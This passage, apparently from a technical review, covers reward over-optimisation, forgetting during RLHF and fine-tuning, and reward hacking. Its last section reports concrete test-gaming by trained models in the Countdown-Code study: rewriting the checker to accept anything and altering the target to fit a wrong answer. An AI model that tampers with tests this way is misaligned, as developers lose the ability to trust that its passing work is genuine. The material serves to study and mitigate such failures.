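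Kwa and colleagues prove that, by contrast, when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no ceiling. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A chat model that used their best example 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13.

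Over-optimisation nevertheless occurs with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the models' errors are related to the true quality of the answers. In their example, a grader scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but mediocre ones erratically, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the grader happened to overrate by a large amount. Selecting hard enough for the score would therefore yield mediocre answers, even though the grader is unbiased.

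### Measuring the curve

Collecting human judgments at every stage of many training runs would be extremely expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the measure of true performance. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score the large one gave it.

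The true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the curve:

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

R is the gain in true reward since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number a reflects how well the proxy works early on, and b how quickly it goes bad. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
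|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

True performance peaks at a d of about 10.3, and beyond a d of about 28 the model is worse than it was before training. At a d of 20, the gain has fallen by about a third, from 3.1 at the peak to 2.0, but the model is still clearly better than it was before training. Stopping earlier would have been better, but someone who saw only the decline might conclude that training had made the model worse overall.

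In the formula, true reward peaks at e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far out, or about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. If the formula holds, a developer who occasionally checks the true reward has a wide margin in which to notice the decline before the model becomes worse than it was at the start.

The peak's location is much less predictable because it is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 10.3 to about 55 and raises the best gain from 3.1 to 10.9. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. More training data for the reward model also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

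Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept, with no training. The formula is slightly different here, R(d) = d(a − bd). They chose it using data for n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

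True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes of language model. They also found that a KL penalty worked only like stopping early, because it kept the model from moving as far without improving the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

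Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in true performance to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus unrelated, bell-shaped noise that varies as much as the true reward does. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

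### Training on preferences directly

Many developers now train without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Over-optimisation can still occur with this method.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as they allowed the models to move further from their starting point. When they limited this movement only loosely, the win rate often peaked after the models had seen only a quarter of the data.

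Gao and colleagues' formula fits these win rates well, but a plain quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall in performance more than they support the exact formula. Model size mattered more than in the earlier study. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest hardly deteriorated with one of the three methods. Size may have mattered more because in direct methods the language model also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model is also a better proxy. GPT-4's verdict is itself a proxy for the judgement of human readers.

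### How much training the data can support

If the proxy comes from limited data, there should be a limit on how hard it is worth optimising. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from the number of comparisons in the data, M. These comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so the most anyone can do with them is pick the best of 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

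This ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by less than 40%. The KL divergence that the developers allow, K, sets a second ceiling of √(2K), and the lower of the two applies. It therefore makes sense to let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one leaves more room to over-optimise without adding any potential gain.

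Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable true reward grew very slowly with the amount of data, roughly as the predicted √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fits about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

For 300,000 comparisons, the rule suggests a K of about 13. Applying that number to a reinforcement learning run would be a mistake, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights existing answers, but did not train a language model on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In reinforcement learning too, though, a tenfold increase in data justifies only a little more optimisation.

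### Fresh feedback

Another option is to stop near the peak, collect new judgments on the model's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. If each new reward model is as good as the first, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the distance of 10.3 in the example above into four equal rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 7.4.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) optimised proxy rewards on tasks without an answer key. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the experts, and their scores counted as the true reward. When the small model itself was the grader, the expert score rose at first and began to fall within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied a lot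 between runs, which suggests that developers have to look for it in each run (later sections cover how).

Ye and Benton got much better results from retraining the grader than from only rewriting its instructions. With new instructions, the story-writing model recovered at most 35% of the improvement available from training on the expert's own scores, mostly before the second round. Even after the update, the grader agreed less with the expert on the optimised stories than it had on the original ones, so the assumption that each round starts afresh did not hold. With retraining, the model recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and Haiku 4.5 recovered all of it with 10 times fewer.

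Ye and Benton also trained directly on the expert's scores, a control that most earlier studies of the curve lack. This raised the story score by 39 points out of 100. But further training led to mode collapse, where a model produces much the same output repeatedly, and they had to stop the runs manually. At least some of the deterioration in long runs therefore happens without a separate, weaker proxy. However, the expert was a language model with flaws, so its scores were not a perfectly accurate reward.

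### Errors that help

A more accurate proxy isn't always better to train on, since giving mediocre answers a low score can speed up learning. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, the pull towards an answer is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose the coding model writes a half-working fix 50% of the time, a full fix 1% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. The pull towards each kind of fix is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the half-working fix and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the full fix, about a sixteenth as strong. The model therefore learns to write half-working fixes reliably first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay at that stage for an arbitrarily long time. If the proxy wrongly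 gives half-working fixes a 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the full fix has a positive pull.

Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests can slow learning if the model is much more likely to write partly correct programs than fully correct ones. When choosing a reward model, developers usually pick the one that most often ranks pairs of answers correctly, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang and colleagues weighted the mistakes by their likely effect on training, and the resulting measure was usually a better predictor of how good the trained language model would be, though sometimes still a weak one.

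Small errors in a proxy can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the proxy is correct except that it gives a useful intermediate stage a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate stage forever. The size of a proxy's error is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do, which depends on where the errors lie and on what the model already tends to do.

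### A competent system can produce the same curve

None of the theories of decline requires the system to lose skill. In each, the true reward falls because the system competently does something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot never gets worse at changing the world, Wang and Huang's agent turns effort into quality as efficiently as before, and the range of possible policies in Karwowski and colleagues' account never shrinks.

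The measurements also score only what a model does by default, so they can't distinguish a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. A language model at a d of 35 in the example above may have learned to pad every answer, or it may have become unable to write a good short one, and the curve would look the same in either case. Gao and colleagues were studying the reward, so they had no reason to run the tests that would tell these apart.

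Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, which looks more like lasting damage, so they checked for it often. In one run, the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. But a model may still have a skill that is hard to recover through training. Ye and Benton used GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt. If an over-optimised model writes nearly the same bad story every time, even a perfect judge would give those stories nearly the same score, leaving almost nothing to reinforce.

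## Loss of skills outside the trained task

Training the coding model to fix bugs can make it worse at translation, even if the tests are flawless. Researchers have known since the 1980s that training a neural network on something new can degrade what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

A network uses the same weights (parameters) for many skills, and training moves them in whatever direction raises the reward. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. It fixes bugs well when a + b = 4 and translates well when a = 1, so at the start it can translate but can't fix bugs. Training only on bug fixing raises both weights equally until they reach 2. The network can now fix bugs, but it translates worse because a is no longer 1.

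Weights of 1 and 3 would have worked for both tasks, but training did not find them because translation had no effect on the reward. Adding some translation practice would lead training to them. A KL penalty on the bug-fixing prompts would not, because it depends only on a + b. It would stop both weights early, perhaps at 1.5, so the model would forget less but also be worse at fixing bugs.

The network in this example forgets even though its reward is accurate. An error in the reward could make the damage greater or smaller. If a proxy reward wrongly set the target for a + b to 6, both weights would end at 3 and translation would be off by 2. If it set the target to 3, both weights would end at 1.5 and translation would be off by 0.5. Only a comparison with a run that uses an accurate reward can separate the effect of the reward error from the forgetting that happens without it.

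### The alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, in which OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, and then applied RLHF. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an example of an "alignment tax".

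Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text greatly reduced the losses. This is the equivalent of adding translation practice for the two-weight network. Raters liked the resulting models as much as the ones trained without these updates. The losses are measured relative to GPT-3 itself, so they combine the effects of imitating people and of reinforcement learning.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of reward training from those of imitation by measuring changes from the end of the imitation stage. The experiments mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the selected answers. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while performance on common sense improved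 at first and then declined.

That last curve looks like over-optimisation, but a flaw in the reward model need not be the cause, because nothing in the training directly rewarded answering common-sense questions. Lin and colleagues had no accurate reward to train on, so their results can't show whether the reward model's errors caused the decline or whether any long training run on conversations could have caused it.

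Lin and colleagues also compared ways to reduce the tax, such as stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. Every method that preserved more of the old skills also gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from simply averaging the model's weights before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × starting weight + α × trained weight.

In the two-weight network, averaging the two versions of the model does no better than stopping early. In a real network it can do better. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the two versions rely on partly different features of the text, so the average can draw on both. They expect averaging to help most where the old and new tasks share features, such as the meanings of words. Averaging only the lower layers, which handle such basic features, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

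Replaying some of the original training data worked less well in this study than it had for OpenAI. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. The replayed text was only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, so most of the model's skills got little or no practice.

Averaging hasn't worked as well elsewhere. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tried it on a coding model and two reasoning models. Mixing in even a small share of the original weights made the coding model and one of the reasoning models perform worse. They suggest this may be because they averaged only two sets of weights, while earlier work often combined eight or more, or because their models had probably moved further from their starting points. Lin and colleagues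 also averaged only two, so the distance seems the more likely explanation. If so, averaging is least reliable after long training runs, when developers may need it most.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.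 A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found much the same with other models and tasks. They also used a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, and took the fine-tuning examples from a larger model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. The loss uses the same subtraction as the earlier measure F, so a negative number means the other skills improved on average.

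| Model | Trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
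| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the losses from fine-tuning are so large that they look like changes of habit rather than lost ability. On a separate conversation test, in which a grader compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. A model that treats every question as an arithmetic puzzle would score zero on this test even if it could still converse.

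Both groups attribute the difference to the source of the answers used in training. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%. Reinforcement learning mostly removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model then gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Fine-tuning on examples that all happen to use B makes the model give B every time. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward reaches the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass.

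Their experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers and reinforced only the model's own correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. So did fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on correct answers the starting model wrote before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made no clear difference, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions.

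### Can KL divergence predict the loss?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose, as a law, that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets outside that task. If the law holds, a developer could estimate the damage without testing the old skills.

The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is strongest in a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network to classify images of digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much of its ability to classify clothing it lost. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

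The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one defined earlier. It weights each answer by how often the starting model gave it, so it rises sharply when the trained model stops giving answers that were once common. The usual direction did nearly as well in the toy experiment, at 93%.

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their own models and found a correlation of only 0.52. Squaring this for comparison with the figures above means that a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The comparison is slightly unfair because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can only do better than a line. Chen and colleagues also pooled very different tasks, which can hide a strong relationship within each task. The divergence reached the hundreds when models were fine-tuned on arithmetic puzzles but stayed below 50 on knowledge questions.

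The law also fails within a single task. When Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on knowledge questions using its own earlier answers, its KL divergence was 39 and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it was fine-tuned on a larger model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 48, but the loss was smaller, at 28.9 points. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from fine-tuning quite well, but it doesn't seem precise enough to replace testing the old skills.

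### What a loophole would add

Both comparisons used rewards that checked for correct answers, so they come close to providing the accurate-reward run that most studies of forgetting lack. They suggest that training on a good reward need not cause much loss of other skills. Neither comparison included a run with a flawed reward, so they don't show how a loophole would have affected those skills.

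In theory, a loophole could lead to either less forgetting or more. For a pass-or-fail reward, the smallest KL divergence from the starting model at which a model always passes is −ln p, where p is the starting model's chance of passing. If the coding model properly fixes a bug in 10% of its attempts and never cheats, this minimum is 2.30. If another 10% of its attempts pass by cheating, p rises to 20% and the minimum falls to 1.61. A loophole that the model already uses sometimes can therefore reduce how much the model has to change to pass every time, which would suggest less forgetting. But a loophole can also keep training going on bugs that no legitimate attempt would fix, which could cause more forgetting.

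How much learning an exploit damages a model's other skills probably depends on how unusual the exploit is. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves on a line, one for its old skills and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the new curve to its target and left the old one almost untouched, while fine-tuning pulled some probability away from the old skills. When the target was further away, reinforcement learning also began to damage the old curve. An exploit very unlike the model's usual answers could be such a distant target, though the simulation is far too simple to show how distant it would have to be to cause damage.

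### Reasoning rewards and perception

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can still damage a particular skill. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images as well as text. The reward covered correct answers to reasoning questions and the required format, in which the model writes out its thinking first. There was no KL penalty. In other runs, Phan and colleagues mixed in general data, such as practice at locating objects and at reading text in images. Their own method, RECAP, also adjusts how much each objective counts during training, with less weight on objectives that have stopped improving and more on those that still fluctuate. These are some of the scores:

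| Benchmark | Start | Reasoning only | General data, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (locating objects) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| VizWiz (questions about photographs) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MMBench (general) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

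Reasoning-only training lowered the model's score by 7.5 points on locating objects and by about 1 point on reading text. It raised the scores on the study's other seven benchmarks, including some that have little to do with mathematics.

Mixing in general data prevented the loss on LISA, fairly clearly because the data included practice at a very similar task. The mixture also included practice at reading text, but it helped less there. Adding a KL penalty to the equal-weights run limited the new skill without preserving the old one, as it did in the two-weight network. The MathVerse score fell from 36.1 to 34.0, while the LISA score barely changed (65.1 against 65.2).

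The drop in performance on LISA may also be partly due to a habit of reasoning at length. In a different run, Phan and colleagues rewarded a model for writing out its reasoning even when it only had to locate an object. The model soon cut this reasoning from several hundred characters to almost nothing, which suggests that the reasoning didn't help. A model that has learned to always reason at length might do worse at such tasks even if its visual ability is unchanged.

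Format can distort these scores far more than that. Vision-R1-7B, a reasoning model that Phan and colleagues tested for comparison, scored exactly 0 on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. Random guessing would have done better, so the model was presumably answering in a form the grader couldn't parse. The same problem can exaggerate improvements. A smaller Qwen model started with 6% on multiple-choice science questions and reached 65% after reinforcement learning that included such questions. Its starting score was below chance, so something besides missing knowledge was lowering it, and the model can't have learned all of that science during the run.

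### Gains and losses in finished models

These experiments mostly use small models and short training runs. Harmon and colleagues instead compared nearly 30 pairs, each a finished model and the version it started from, on about 100 sets of questions.

Harmon and colleagues compare the models question by question because averages can hide forgetting. Suppose a model scores 80% both before and after training, but 10% of all questions have gone from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that went from right to wrong, then subtract the number expected from lucky guesses. If the model guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its original 80% includes about 6.7 points of lucky guesses. If each of those has a 20% chance of being wrong after training, luck accounts for 1.3 of the 10 points lost, and the estimate of real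 forgetting is 8.7 points. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a question that it half knows can also go from right to wrong without any forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues found mostly what they call low forgetting (below 10%) or moderate forgetting (10% to 20%). Training base models to follow instructions or to reason caused moderate or high forgetting mainly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and it brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less. The losses were much milder than older research on catastrophic forgetting would suggest, and the gains often outweighed them.

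The worst losses came more from failures to follow instructions than from missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, lost correct answers in every category, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, or gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. A later section covers tests for this.

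The survey found no clear difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. But the finished models differ in data, starting point and length of training, any of which could hide a difference. Controlled experiments are better evidence on whether the two methods differ in forgetting, though the survey is better evidence of what happens in practice.

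In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They trained seven open models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general data and either legal or medical data. They then tested what the models could do, how they behaved by default and how reliably they followed formats and instructions. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered scores by about 12.7% on average, relative to their starting values. Training on preferences with DPO lowered them by 2.4% to 2.7%.

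The fine-tuning used no reward, so a reward error can't explain its much larger losses. The averages also include changes that are not losses of capability. For instance, Gemma models wrote 39% shorter answers after fine-tuning on legal data, and they more often refused tasks with missing information, which is sometimes the right response.

Some of the losses look more like capability loss. Llama models did 29% worse on multilingual tests after fine-tuning on legal data. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its scores for knowledge and instruction following but did 16% worse on the multilingual tests. A company that checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed this drop. Unlike in Harmon and colleagues' survey, larger models did not consistently lose less in these experiments.

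Preference training also recovered some of what fine-tuning had damaged. Llama models followed instructions 13.5% less well after fine-tuning, but only 1.7% less well after subsequent DPO. This second round of training, on a proxy for human judgment, made the models more competent, so fine-tuning may have suppressed the skill without erasing it.

These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning, because DPO does not sample fresh answers from the model as reinforcement learning does. Thede and colleagues also used GRPO to train their medium-sized models on legal data. The average loss of ability was similar to that with DPO, but some models lost more of their ability to follow formats and instructions.

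Each remedy that Thede and colleagues tried involved a trade-off. Replacing the legal data with general data improved some skills and worsened others. Averaging the weights, or training only a small set of added weights, reduced forgetting but also lost some of the improvement on legal tasks.

### Does a less accurate reward cause more forgetting?

To show that the proxy itself caused a loss of skill, we need to compare training runs that differ only in the reward. Kim and Seo (2024) come close to this in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They built simple rewards by hand and trained the same starting model on each. The crudest reward counted only the words in an answer. Others multiplied the word count by a score for avoiding repetition, and then also by a score for relevance to the question.

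Kim and Seo's full hand-made reward combined length, lack of repetition and relevance for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it dropped length and scored similarity to a reference answer instead. They measured the results with StarlingRM-34B, a large reward model, and also trained a model directly on it.

The table shows how often each reward ranked pairs of answers correctly on a standard test of reward models, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, and the trained model's score on a set of other language tasks.

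| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Win rate (%) | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length only | 52.2 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length and no repetition | 51.2 | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length, no repetition and relevance | 45.4 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Full hand-made reward | 59.5 | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B (another reward model) | 70.6 | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B (the yardstick) | 85.1 | 44.0 | 17.3 |

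Training on length alone reduced the score on other tasks by 27.5 points, despite a KL penalty. Training on the comparison reward reduced it by 17.6 points. We shouldn't treat the comparison reward as accurate and attribute the 9.9-point difference to the crude length proxy, because the same reasoning would make the full hand-made reward, which caused no loss, better than an accurate one.

StarlingRM-34B is a proxy, so this isn't a proper control with an accurate reward. The results do show that the reward that ranks answers most accurately isn't necessarily the safest for a model's other skills. StarlingRM-34B ranked far more pairs correctly than any hand-made reward, but training on it halved the score on other tasks. The full hand-made reward ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, yet training on it fully preserved that score.

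A likely reason is that training on the full reward gave the model practice at short, definite answers, which many of the other tasks require. When Kim and Seo assigned the two kinds of question at random, the score fell from 34.9 to 28.4. So a skill may survive if training happens to exercise it, even when the reward is flawed in other ways.

The size of these losses is less certain than the scores suggest, because the other tasks are scored by how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference. If the reference is the single word "positive", a model that replies with just that word scores 100, while one that uses it in a 50-word explanation scores about 4. In a parallel experiment on different data, training on length alone nearly tripled the average answer length, from 126 tokens to 351. The model that scored 7.4 may therefore still give mostly correct answers, but within much longer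 replies. Asking it for one-word replies would be a simple way to test this.

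## When learning an exploit displaces the real skill

Reading comprehension and translation declined in these experiments because training did not reward them. A loophole can also harm the skill the reward is meant to teach, because improving at the task adds no reward once cheating earns the maximum.

Suppose the coding model makes eight attempts at each bug, and GRPO compares their scores. An honest attempt succeeds about a third of the time, while an attempt that rewrites the test file always passes. The table shows how the pushes change as the number of cheating attempts in a group increases.

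| Cheats | Honest passes | Honest failures | Push on each pass or cheat | Push on each failure | Total push on honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −2.89 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

When no attempts cheat, training works as intended. When two do, each cheat and each proper fix gets +1.00, because only the score counts. But the honest attempts also include four failures, so their values add up to −2.00, while those for the cheats add up to +2.00. As a result, cheating becomes more common.

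When seven of the eight attempts cheat, the remaining honest attempt can't earn a positive advantage. Its advantage is −2.65 if it fails and zero if it succeeds, since all eight scores are then equal. Once all eight cheat, the scores are equal again, and the model learns nothing more from that bug.

If a share x of all attempts cheat and a share s of the honest ones succeed, then

average reward = x + (1 − x)s.

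Raising s, the success rate of honest attempts, by one percentage point adds 1 − x points of reward, where x is the share of attempts in which the model cheats. The gain is a full point if the model never cheats, a tenth of a point if it cheats 90% of the time, and nothing if it always cheats. Raising x by one percentage point adds 1 − s points, which is 0.67 when honest attempts succeed a third of the time but only 0.1 when they succeed 90% of the time. More cheating therefore adds more reward on harder problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that, among models that had learned to exploit a loophole, those trained on harder problems did about 4 points worse once the loophole was removed than those trained on easier ones.

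This mechanism explains why a model stops learning, but not why it would forget. When all eight attempts cheat, training neither strengthens nor weakens the ability to fix bugs, so the model may miss an improvement without losing a capability.

The model could actually lose its bug-fixing skill in two ways. While cheating is spreading, updates that strongly penalise failed honest attempts also penalise the sound steps in them, which the model needs for its successful fixes. Later, updates unrelated to bug fixing, such as those from formatting differences between attempts, may erode the unused skill.

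### An arithmetic puzzle with a loophole

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can check both the proxy and the true reward exactly. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It then returns edited versions of both files.

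The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checking code accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. Training used the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward.

In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A solution exists (83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10), but two of the trained models failed to find it. One replaced the checking code with a line that accepts anything and left the answer empty. The other wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to match. Both earned a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

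Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same loophole was available throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. When it could not find a solution, o4-mini had occasionally cheated. The researchers kept every example that passed the tests, as is common practice, so the data included roughly 190 successful cheats, about 1.2% of the examples.

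After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, and both cheated on over 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Even a few examples can matter because reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model already does at least occasionally. In a simplified simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits correlated with reward become more common, but a trait that appears in none of the model's attempts cannot spread.

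Each training step in *Countdown-Code* used 256 attempts, eight for each of 32 puzzles. A model that cheats 1.2% of the time would produce about three cheats per step. If one of them is the only success among the eight attempts at its puzzle, it gets an advantage of +2.65. A model that cheats once in 100,000 attempts would typically train for hundreds of steps before it cheated, and the run might end before then.

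The proportion of cheating examples also matters. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three started cheating earlier when the proportion of cheats was higher. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion, even with only 100 cheating examples. The same model had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheats but over 15,000 honest solutions. The honest solutions may have made it better at the puzzles, so it had less to gain from cheating.

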